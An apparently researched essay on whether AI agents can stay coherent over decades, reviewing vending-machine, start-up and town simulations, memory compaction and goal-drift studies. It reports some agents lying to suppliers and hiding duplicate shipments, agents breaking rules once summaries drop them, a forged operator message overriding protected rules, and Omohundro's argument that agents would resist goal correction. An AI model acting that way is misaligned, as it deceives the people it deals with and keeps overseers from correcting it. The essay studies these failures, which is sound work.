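| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

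A later model, Claude Fable 5.2, came only twelfth, according to a Chinese report of 15 November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

The best agents no longer seem to collapse. The leaderboard gives Astra's average with a margin of ±$1,074. If one of its five runs had earned nothing and the other four equal amounts, the standard deviation would have been about $8,700 and the standard error about $3,900. The published margin is far below both, so Astra probably had no run like Sonnet's worst one, whichever of the two the margin represents. Andon Labs also reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. These models also buy stock at good prices, so a higher score may reflect better haggling more than better coherence.

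People often compare these scores with a human figure of about $63,000, four times Astra's balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could make; no person has earned that amount in the test. The only measured human result is the $844 from the first version, which had a different length and different rules. No one knows how much a typical shopkeeper would make in the simulated year, or whether they would lose interest and stop restocking partway through.

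A high balance also doesn't mean that the agent behaved as its owner would want. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. When Grok 4.7 received some shipments twice, it wrote a standing policy in its notes to hide this.

### Start-ups that run out of money

Other simulated businesses are harder to keep running. *YC-Bench* gives an agent eight employees and $200,000 and has it choose contracts for a year. About a third of the clients are dishonest, and their jobs grow to at least three times the advertised amount of work once the agent accepts them. A missed deadline costs 35% of the promised fee, and each completed job raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it.

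Twelve models ran the company three times each, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. Eight models went bankrupt at least once, but none did in all three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of $1.27 million, and GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Five models made a profit on average, but only three beat their starting capital consistently.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt twice, although its notes were often right. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote a correct formula for whether a job was feasible and a rule to take one job at a time. On turn 8 it accepted four jobs without inspecting any. Later it stopped updating its notes, which still showed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. An agent built on Grok 4.20 recorded that its money would last a month, but left one job unfinished for 81 days until the company failed. Even Opus once took a job in August from a client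 on its own blacklist.

The simulation leaves out a lot. The agent can't hire or fire anyone, dishonest clients are the only disruption, and every important quantity is available as a number. Three runs per model are also too few to estimate how often each one fails.

*CEO-Bench* (2026) extends the period to 500 simulated days. The strongest agents wrote software to forecast when customers would leave and how much cash the company would have, but most of the leading models still struggled to finish without going bankrupt. So a model that can run a vending machine for a year may not be able to run a start-up for that long. Other researchers have built simulations of online shops, a supermarket and several stores that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* (2026), which lists these simulations, warns that it is hard to tell from the final result why an agent succeeded or failed.

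### Fifteen days in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five groups of ten agents for 15 days, each group in its own copy of a simulated town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents had jobs such as engineer or conflict mediator, kept diaries, and could pass laws by a 70% vote. Each agent needed energy to survive, and the others could vote to remove it. The paper describes the 15 days as real time in one place and as simulated time in another. The two probably matched, because the town kept New York time and took in live news and weather.

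All the copies had the same rules and starting conditions. Only the models differed.

| Model behind the agents | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 58 proposals, no recorded crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Crime kept rising |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Crime rose, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | All dead within four days |
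| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Little crime, no votes |

Survival is a weak measure of coherence, because nobody gave the agents a task to finish. The Gemini agents all survived while committing arson and developing shared stories with no basis in the state of the town. In the mixed town, the agents voted to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, and the survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival, but Lux never appeared. They acted consistently with one another and with their plan, but the plan relied on a false record.

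There is some better evidence that an agent could keep a project going. On day 12, a Claude agent in the mixed town published an analysis of 2,110 tool calls. The analysis built on four earlier papers from the town and included predictions that could be checked later.

Each version ran several times with the same broad outcome, but the detailed figures come from one run per town. The towns also used the companies' cheaper models, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable ones. Sonnet 4.6, the model behind the stable town, went bankrupt in two of its three start-up runs, so how long an agent stays on course depends on the job as well as the model.

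### Success, collapse and not much in between

The average can be misleading when runs of the same model end this far apart. Sonnet 4.6 averaged $103,000 in the start-up test, but two of its three companies went bankrupt and ended with roughly nothing, so the third must have ended with about $310,000.

Some of this split comes from the rules of the simulations. A company that loses a little more money every month appears to fail suddenly because the run stops when its balance falls below zero. The vending agents changed more abruptly. An agent that had been running its shop well could stop using its tools after misunderstanding one delivery. But daily tool use also fell over time in the first vending test, partly because some runs had ended early and partly because agents such as o3-mini went through long idle periods. An agent may therefore decline unnoticed before it visibly fails. Chen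 and colleagues open their survey with failures that are similarly easy to miss, including an agent that declares a half-finished job done.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that outcomes "cluster rather than spread", but five towns are too few to tell clusters from a spread. Unlike in the business tests, repeated runs of the same town ended similarly, so the contrast was between models. In the start-up test, luck or small early choices could lead the same model to profit or bankruptcy.

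The signs often appear early. The start-ups' results diverged about 60 days into the year, when the better agents had settled on one or two clients and were earning their trust. The towns diverged within the first week. This fits the falling hazard rate Ord found in METR's data. Early signs would let the owner of a new agent catch many bad runs quickly, but they give much less protection against a slightly generous payout rule, which does no visible harm for years.

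### Shops with real customers

Agents have also run shops in real time, usually with people nearby to help. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and played the part of the wholesaler. The shop lost money. At one point the agent insisted that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie, and it returned to normal only after persuading itself that the episode was an April Fool's joke. The shop did better in a second phase, but by then Anthropic had changed the model twice, improved the tools and added another agent as chief executive. The two phases together lasted for months, but no single agent ran the shop unaided for that whole time.

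Andon Labs was running other vending machines by then. None of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its staff, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly and put too much weight on pleasing customers. One offered customers credits that amounted to a loan on terrible terms.

That December, the *Wall Street Journal* and Anthropic's red team, which looks for weaknesses, set up a test kiosk in the newspaper's offices. One Claude agent ran it and another acted as chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that they started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Supervision by a second agent evidently did not prevent the overspending.

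Andon Labs later put agents called Luna and Mona in charge of physical shops. Distill Intelligence's news summary *Andon Labs* reports that Mona reached 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales. Those sales are a sign of activity, but they don't show whether the shop made a profit, and Mona knowingly lost money on at least one event for the publicity.

The most recent evidence, from late 2026, is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and try to make money from real customers. The page lists 15 businesses, which together had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. Every one had lost money. These results are much worse than those from the simulated machine, where the best agent turned $500 into more than $15,000. But they don't prove that the agents lost coherence, because most new businesses lose money at first and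 inventing a business is harder than restocking a machine.

The AI Village, a public experiment that the non-profit Sage opened in April 2025, has lasted longer than most of these shops. Its agents have worked together for a few hours on most working days. But Sage regularly gives them a new goal and adds new models as companies release them, so no agent has had to pursue one aim for the whole time.

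### The longest run without help

A run counts as unaided only if people leave the agent's plan alone and the model and harness stay the same throughout. The longest such run among these cases, in calendar time, is the 15 days of the simulated towns. Counting the towns is generous, because their agents had roles rather than one assigned goal. Twenty years is about 490 times as long as 15 days, or nearly nine doublings.

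For an agent with one assigned goal, the best evidence is the simulated year of running a vending machine, which the leading models now complete profitably and fairly steadily. The run involves many messages but takes little real time. The first vending test got through 2,000 messages in five to ten hours, and at that pace 6,000 messages would take 15 to 30 hours. The simulated start-ups' year took even less time, between 3 and 70 minutes on average, depending on the model.

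A simulated year leaves out much of the time it covers. The start-up's clock jumps from one event to the next, so the agent never has to get through three weeks in which nothing happens. The agent also has the end date in advance, and under the vending agent's instructions only the final bank balance counts. An agent may therefore lose nothing by neglecting its suppliers in December, whereas whoever manages a charity's endowment has to keep it in good order indefinitely.

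Simulated customers also behave differently from real ones. They buy according to a formula, while an office worker may ask for a discount every day until the agent gives in. An agent may also already know the formula. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of a test, and it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. Some of its suspicions were correct, since Andon Labs publishes a list of the problems its simulation can cause. Its low score is therefore weaker evidence of how it would run a real machine.

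The same model also ran each simulated business from the first day to the last, but in a real year the owner may have to replace it. A newer model isn't always better at the job. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5 with the same vending machine. A charity that changed models once a year would do so 19 times in two decades, and each new model would have to take over its predecessor's notes and half-finished plans.

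## Can an agent's memory last for decades?

An agent can store what it knows in its context window, in files outside the model, or in the model's weights (parameters). Each loses information in a different way.

The context window is the most convenient place for memory, because the model can use everything in it at once, but it fills up quickly. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that ten billion hold about eight months. At that rate, twenty years would take 300 billion tokens. Text uses far fewer tokens than screenshots, but when Chroma tested 18 models in 2025, it found that they became less reliable as their input got longer, according to a passage quoted in *Long context*, a page of technical notes.

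Files have practically unlimited room, and they don't lose old notes as new ones are added. An agent can keep a chronological log, a database with tables and links between facts, or a vector database, which turns each note into a list of numbers so that the agent can search by meaning. But *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that agents do worse when their stores grow without limit, because errors in old notes spread into new work. Notes can also go out of date without any sign. If the charity's agent searches in 2041 for the tax rules on scholarships, a note from 2027 matches the question about as well as a current one.

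A model's weights hold what it learned in training, and in most agents they stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as a model updating its weights. In that sense, an agent with fixed weights learns nothing while it works, even if it keeps notes. Further training can change the weights, but it may damage what the model learned earlier.

### One instruction, summarised again and again

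Suppose that in year three the donor writes that her gift is for nursing students, including midwives, who have no other grant. After one compaction, the agent's summary might read "gift for nursing students without a grant". Later it might become "gift for health students in need", then "gift for students in need". Each is a fair summary of the one before, but the last would let the agent pay an engineering student.

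Repeated summarizing can also exaggerate a statement. In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in which a user tells an agent, "I like mild spicy food." The agent's memory shortens this to "likes spicy food", and a later rewrite turns it into "loves very spicy food". The agent then suggests chicken wings with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies. They did not measure how often this kind of exaggeration happens.

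In both cases the model writes each summary from the previous summary instead of the original. Once a summary drops "mild", nothing in the text shows that the word is missing, so the next summary starts from the wrong fact.

Small losses add up over many summaries. If each summary keeps a given detail with probability 0.99, the chance that the detail survives 100 summaries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An endowment agent that summarizes its context once a quarter would keep about 45% of such details for twenty years. If it summarized daily, it would keep practically none. To keep half of them through 7,300 daily summaries, it could lose no more than about one detail in 10,500 each time.

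The calculation assumes that every detail has the same chance of surviving. In practice, the agent will probably keep mentioning the payout rate, because it uses the rate at every review. A condition that matters once in five years is much easier to leave out.

### Rules that disappear

*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. In each test, an agent received a rule, did a long stretch of harmless work, and then was asked to do something the rule forbade. For example, an assistant that must not email anyone outside the company might be asked to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked whether the agent's final action had the forbidden effect.

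Seven models took nine such tests three times each. None broke a rule that was still in the context window. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek's model broke the rule in 16 of 27 runs after compaction and in 10 of 27 with no rule. Chen takes this as evidence that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference could easily be chance.

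The agents broke the rule because it was missing from the summary. Three other models classified 81 summaries by majority vote, and only 18 of the summaries had kept the rule. None of those 18 runs ended in a violation, compared with 40% of the other 63. Chen also removed the rule from a summary by hand, and GLM-5.1 then broke it in 60% of runs, but the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back.

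It also mattered which model wrote the summary. Chen had three models continue from one another's summaries and found these violation rates, with 15 runs for each pair:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record was therefore due to its summaries more than to any special obedience.

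Compaction most affected rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, raising violations by 50 percentage points. The increase was only six points for general safety rules, such as not deleting a company's live database, which models often follow without being told. The donor's condition is specific to one charity, so no model would guess it.

Violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction, and the endowment would need at least 80 rounds. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the rates may be lower in a harness that allows longer ones. Even with a 300-word limit, the longest tested, the rule survived only 88% of the time. If the chance were the same at every compaction, half of such rules would be lost after five or six rounds. GLM-5.1 also broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs with the summariser from LangMem, which is popular software for building agents.

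### Protected rules and unaltered logs

In Chen's remedy, the harness stores the rule in a protected record and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and used about 47 tokens per rule. It also didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of similar requests that the rule allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was part of an uncompacted history.

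If the charity added a rule of this length every week for twenty years, the record would grow to about 49,000 tokens, which fits in a modern context window. It is unclear whether an agent would follow all 1,040 rules, since Chen tested a protected rule among only 15 others. A simpler harness that always kept the oldest message also prevented violations, but only because the tests began with the rule, so it would not preserve a rule added in year three.

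Protected rules sometimes have to change. The trustees may legally widen the nursing gift in year twelve, and the agent has to know that the instruction really comes from them. When Chen added a message that was forged to look like it came from the operator and cancelled the protected rule, agents broke the rule in 17% of runs. Labelling the rule as impossible to override in conversation reduced this only to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a separate channel that nobody can imitate by writing text to the agent.

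Somebody also has to recognise a rule before the harness can protect it. For everything else, Lam and colleagues propose keeping a full log that the agent can add to but never alter. The agent works from its summaries, which the system periodically corrects against the log. If each summary adds at most ε of error, T summaries add at most T × ε. If the system checks the log after every N summaries, the error stays below about N × ε, plus whatever the check fails to correct. If an agent compacted its context 80 times and the system checked the log every tenth time, new errors would build up over only ten summaries between checks.

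This result assumes that the check works. Making it work is the hard part, and Lam and colleagues have not tested their design. Parts of the design could do harm. It gives a memory less weight the longer the agent goes without using it, and removes or archives the memory when the weight gets too low. In one version of their formula, the weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 every year. A donor's condition that nobody has needed for five years would then have 0.7% of its original weight, although it would still be just as binding. The design also rejects new information that contradicts protected facts. Lam and colleagues admit that this could block real changes, such as a user's new address.

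### Does an agent need to learn in its weights?

Even a perfect log contains only what someone wrote down. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that AI models can't replace most employees because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after deployment. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written advice, which would not teach any child to play. He had also seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo improvements he had worked out with it, because a summary of their earlier work left out the reasons for them.

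Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. In December 2025, he still thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the first essay, in comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, that the gap between AI and human learning was one of degree. He thought people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. AI models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but they are improving on both counts. Work on an endowment is hard for anyone to judge, though, when the results take fifteen years to arrive.

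Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, has a deeper objection to relying on notes. In the discussion of *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he pointed out that no text in the context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-3. He described someone who spends weeks taking apart a machine unlike anything on the internet and can then answer new questions about it within a second. He thought this kind of understanding had to be in the weights.

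Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, made the argument more precise with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on what the books teach. To produce each token, a model passes the text through a fixed series of layers, and later layers cannot send their results back to earlier ones. To understand eigenvectors, the model first has to understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and Byrnes thinks it would run out of layers. Taking notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to make sense of the notes from scratch at every token. A human student doesn't have this problem because her brain changes as she reads.

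One commenter replied that writing lets a model get around the limit. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own early layers, and build the next idea on it. Reinforcement learning could train it to write better explanations. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the model's own notes are just more text. Nobody has run the experiment, so the question remains open.

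The endowment agent could manage for a long time without this ability, because most of what it has to remember is facts and rules in familiar terms. It would have trouble if a completely new kind of investment appeared in year twelve, but other people would probably write about it too, and a newer model could learn the concept in training. Byrnes's argument is more serious for the hearing-aid firm, whose engineers might develop ideas that nobody outside the firm writes about.

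*When Memories Get Good*, a relatively optimistic essay, argues that long context windows, short notes and detailed documentation are enough for most jobs. After each task, the agent notes a few things it should always remember and saves a full account to disk. In the essay's example, which uses made-up numbers, an agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each. The notes fill half of a million-token window in 50 days, after which a newer model takes over and compresses them. At that rate, the agent would write 73 million tokens of notes in twenty years and would have to compress them to less than 1% of their length to fit the same space. The endowment's agent, writing one set of notes per quarterly review, would produce only 80,000 tokens in that time, which would fit without compression.

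The essay attributes the poor quality of today's notes to models being bad at guessing what a later session will need. It suggests training them to do this better. One copy of a model would do a task and write notes, another copy would use those notes for further tasks, and the score would depend on how both performed. None of the tasks would have to be long, though the essay's author hadn't tried the idea. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues more generally that memory stored outside the model may be enough, even if brains don't work that way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

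### Experiments with learning after release

Some researchers are now changing the weights of models while they are in use. Bansal (2026), in *Let's (not) Just Put Things in Context*, made small updates to a model's weights based on the text it was given. This raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by 12.6 percentage points on one collection of long-text tasks and 14.1 on another, and was a better use of computing power than longer reasoning. NVIDIA reports that models with only 3 billion parameters kept improving as the context grew, with no sign of a limit, when they used TTT-E2E, a method that stores what a model reads in its weights as it reads.

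A commenter on Byrnes's essay also mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026. It uses a second network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of extra weights for the model. Byrnes didn't consider this real continual learning. All three methods help a model absorb a text, which is very different from building up skill at a job over twenty years.

The long-standing problem with such updates is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task often gets much worse at earlier ones. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) notes that the same network can typically do both tasks well if it trains on them together, so the cause usually isn't a lack of capacity. The charity could therefore train its agent's model on old cases along with new ones, if it had kept the old ones.

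Besides retaining what it has learned, an agent has to discard knowledge that is no longer true. Training a model to imitate improved versions of its own answers tends to preserve old knowledge but doesn't replace outdated facts well. Reinforcement learning during use is better at replacing them, but misleading rewards can easily disrupt it. An agent managing an endowment would receive many misleading rewards, since a reckless investment may do well for years.

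### When the model itself is replaced

Whatever an agent stores in its weights belongs to one model, and models don't stay on the market for long. Anthropic first released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, after 16 months. Claude 3 Opus lasted 22 months, from March 2024 to January 2026. At that rate, the endowment would need 11 to 15 models over twenty years, even if the charity adopted each one on the day it came out.

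The charity could avoid this by downloading a model whose developer publishes the weights. It would then have to keep the software and hardware running until 2046, and the model would learn about anything that happened after 2026 only through its files. Most charities would probably prefer to change models.

A new model can take over the log, the protected rules, the donor's letters and any programs its predecessor wrote. It can't take over the predecessor's weights, so if the old model had learned from experience by updating them, the charity would have to train the new one on the same records. The new model could then learn only the lessons those records contain. An agent that keeps everything in files loses less when the model changes, which is a reason to use files even if learning in the weights becomes practical.

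But different models can read the same files differently. *When Memories Get Good* reports that Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up an irrelevant note about apples, which Claude ignores. In Chen's experiment, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, while Claude broke it in 33% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. A successor may therefore be more or less careful than its predecessor with the same notes. Developers can test this without waiting years by switching models in the middle of many short jobs and checking whether the new model still follows the donor's conditions.

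A change of model can also correct old mistakes. A better model might check the original figures and notice that the payout rule is too generous. For that to happen, the charity has to keep the figures and ask the new model to review them, instead of just giving it the latest summary.

### What better files cannot fix

Most of the losses described so far are engineering problems. A harness can keep original documents, protect the rules the trustees have approved, date every note and make backups, even if the model has never practised a twenty-year task. A model can also learn from short tasks to write clearer notes for its successor and to look up the original when a summary seems vague.

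Deciding what to record is harder, as Ruthenis pointed out about handing over a job. Saving everything only postpones the decision, since somebody still has to know what to look for. Some knowledge is hard to write down, such as a feeling for which applicants are likely to drop out, and a new model would have to develop it again. A good record can still be out of date. The agent's payout rule might have assumed that investments would earn 6% a year, which nobody wrote down because everyone expected it. A successor in year fifteen could then recover the rule word for word and find no reason to doubt it.

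## Do an agent's goals stay the same as it runs?

An agent with perfect records could still stop acting on them. According to an old argument, a capable agent wouldn't, because anyone who wants something usually has a reason to keep wanting it.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this to advanced AI systems of any design. Suppose the charity's endowment agent has the goal of funding scholarships, and somebody offers to change that goal to planting trees. The agent judges the offer by its current goal. Accepting would mean that fewer students get scholarships, so it refuses. Omohundro concluded that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions, the scoring rules they use to rank possible outcomes.

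He also expected systems that improve themselves to make vague goals precise. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), his talk on the same ideas, gives the example of a chess program that must also play checkers and so has to decide how much each game matters. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless designers work against them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that others can blackmail, which might gain by giving itself a strong aversion to paying.

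The argument covers changes that an agent can foresee and refuse. It assumes that one lasting preference guides all the agent's choices, and that the agent cares about what happens after the change, which a model trained on short tasks may not. A language model with a page of instructions may not fit this description. The instructions are text in its context window, and the model chooses each action based on everything there, including emails, old trades and its own earlier replies. If the emails and old replies gradually gain influence, the agent's goals could change without it ever having a chance to refuse.

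Even where the argument works, the agent has reason to protect whatever goal it has at the time. If by year nine the agent has come to care more about avoiding losses than about scholarships, it has a reason to resist the trustees who try to correct it.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well language models keep to a goal given in a prompt. Each model managed a portfolio for a fictional firm. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent received new prices and traded stocks. Its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of its context) told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The researchers set up the market so that the two goals required different stocks.

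They then put the agent under pressure to pursue the other goal. It read news about rivals doing better, emails from unhappy clients and employees, and distracting technical questions. Once it started buying the wrong stocks, it also read favorable news about the fund's new direction. None of the messages contained an explicit instruction to change its goal. The most effective ones appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by explaining how a change of strategy would help pension funds. A charity's agent will get many similar appeals from applicants who need the money but don't qualify.

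The researchers measured drift by comparing the share of money an agent invested in the right stocks under pressure with the share it invested in them without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift score was 0.2. They ran every test 20 times.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 quarters. Their drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. The more capable models drifted more in the profit version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should spend its whole budget on it. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a loose instruction, since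 a human manager might also assume that clients' concerns about pollution matter.

Agents had more trouble when they had to switch goals. In another test, the system prompt told them to pursue profit first, as a means to an end, and to switch to low emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even though some included 64 quarters of seeking profit. Those 64 quarters are 16 simulated years, but the whole history was only slightly more than 90,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Under the hardest conditions, Sonnet did keep a few old stocks that it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks.

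### Habit can keep an agent on course or take it off

To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit-seeking phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the distance between the instructions and the current decision was probably not the main cause.

They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies with random strings. An agent that copied the pattern in its context would keep producing nonsense and fail to trade. Agents drifted more when the history contained more nonsense, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive, but it agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that models make more arithmetic mistakes after reading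 their own earlier ones.

Copying its past actions can also make an agent look loyal to its goal. An agent that buys the right stocks in the first quarter can resist 29 quarters of pressure by repeating that choice. The charity's agent might seem committed to its goal for years, as long as every review calls for roughly the same decisions. It would run into trouble when it had to do something different, such as cutting payments after a crash.

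These results concern goals given in a prompt. Arike and colleagues note that, in other studies, models have sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. If so, Omohundro's argument may apply better to what a model learned in training than to the charity's page of instructions.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, using an explicit prompt and ten runs per experiment. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 quarters of pressure. Only GPT-4o mini, the one model carried over from the earlier study, drifted.

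The newer models did much worse when they inherited GPT-4o mini's work. The researchers took a run in which it had drifted for 30 quarters and had each of the other models continue it for ten more. In a separate test, one model worked towards profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. They also contradicted the system prompt in a user message to see which the agent would obey.

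| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After a new system prompt | When a user message contradicted the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal | Obeyed the system prompt in 100% of runs |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal | Obeyed the system prompt in 100% of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually knew the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually adopted the new goal | Obeyed the system prompt more often than without reasoning |
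| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | Usually knew the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal | Mostly obeyed the user |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Adopted the new goal | Mostly obeyed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopted the drift | Kept the old goal | Came next after the GPT models |

Whether a model obeyed the system prompt over a user did not reliably predict how it would behave after taking over a task from another model. Qwen3 usually obeyed the system prompt when a user contradicted it, but it still drifted from its goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. The wording of the prompt also mattered, since GPT-5-mini kept to its goal only when the prompt explicitly counted stocks the fund already held as part of the budget.

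Taking over was hardest after a planned change of goal. GPT-4o mini spent 32 quarters pursuing low emissions and ten more in which it should have been seeking profit, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the environmental stocks GPT-4o mini had bought. A charity's new agent could make a similar mistake by awarding this year's scholarships correctly while leaving an unsuitable portfolio in place.

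This matters for the endowment because each new model would take over from an older and probably weaker one. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, since the old agent's messages appeared in the new model's context as if the new model had written them. The charity could give a new model the trustees' instructions and the accounts, and warn it that its predecessor may have drifted from its goals. But the new model would still inherit the old portfolio and any policies in the notes.

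Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths put it under pressure to treat the sickest first. Inherited drift was rarer here, and only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably when taking over under pressure. The researchers think this is mainly because sorting a queue offers fewer choices than running a portfolio. A drift score measures only departure from instructions, and in this test many people would prefer the agent that drifted.

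An agent can also be too steady. Qwen3 and the version of Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to their old goal after the system prompt changed. If the trustees lawfully widened the nursing gift in year twelve, such an agent might keep rejecting student midwives. The charity needs an agent that ignores pressure from applicants but accepts changes from the trustees.

### Losing a commitment and misapplying one

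The endowment agent could fail its nursing students by dropping the grants from its plans, which *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) calls commitment drift. It could also remember the grants but pay them to students on the wrong course, which the paper calls binding drift. A reminder of the plan would help with a forgotten grant, but it wouldn't help much if the agent kept attaching the grant to the wrong people.

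He tried to separate them in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. In his harness, the language model could only make proposals, while ordinary code controlled what was recorded as true. The code also stored plans for the agent to follow. The agent never abandoned its plan while this storage was on. When it was switched off, the abandonment score rose from 0 to the maximum of 1, but the agent still took no actions aimed at the wrong object.

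This result is less striking than it looks because, when the store was off, the code still worked out the plan that the full system would have made but didn't show it to the agent. A score of 1 therefore means that an agent failed to follow a plan it had never seen. The comparison also used only one game and three runs for each setting, and the score was undefined in one of the runs without the store. None of the 52 runs in the whole project completed a level.

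Arjmandi could not produce binding drift. He switched off the part of the harness that reminded the model which object each goal was about, and nothing changed, because the code already checked which object each action affected. For the charity, this suggests having a program compare each payment with the list of eligible students before the money leaves the account.

The distinction is useful even though the experiment is weak. When Arike and colleagues asked their agents to state their goals at the end of a run, GPT-4o mini usually gave a wrong goal, so its owner could have discovered the problem by asking. Several of the newer models that took over from it stated the right goal but still held the wrong stocks, so the owner would have had to look at the portfolio.

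### Does greater capability bring coherence?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, doubted that smarter agents are automatically more coherent, pointing out that humans are very clever and constantly undermine their own plans. If he is right, the charity can't simply wait for better models. He tested the link between intelligence and coherence by surveying scientists he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, people, organisations and other living things. Five ranked these by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence, without knowing what he expected to find. Within every category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

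The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people may see incoherence wherever they fail to understand a plan, so that a crow looks less coherent than a sea anemone only because its aims are harder to guess. An agent can also become less coherent but more effective. If its ability grows from 10 units to 100 while the share it directs at its goal falls from half to a fifth, it applies 20 units to the goal instead of 5.

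Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

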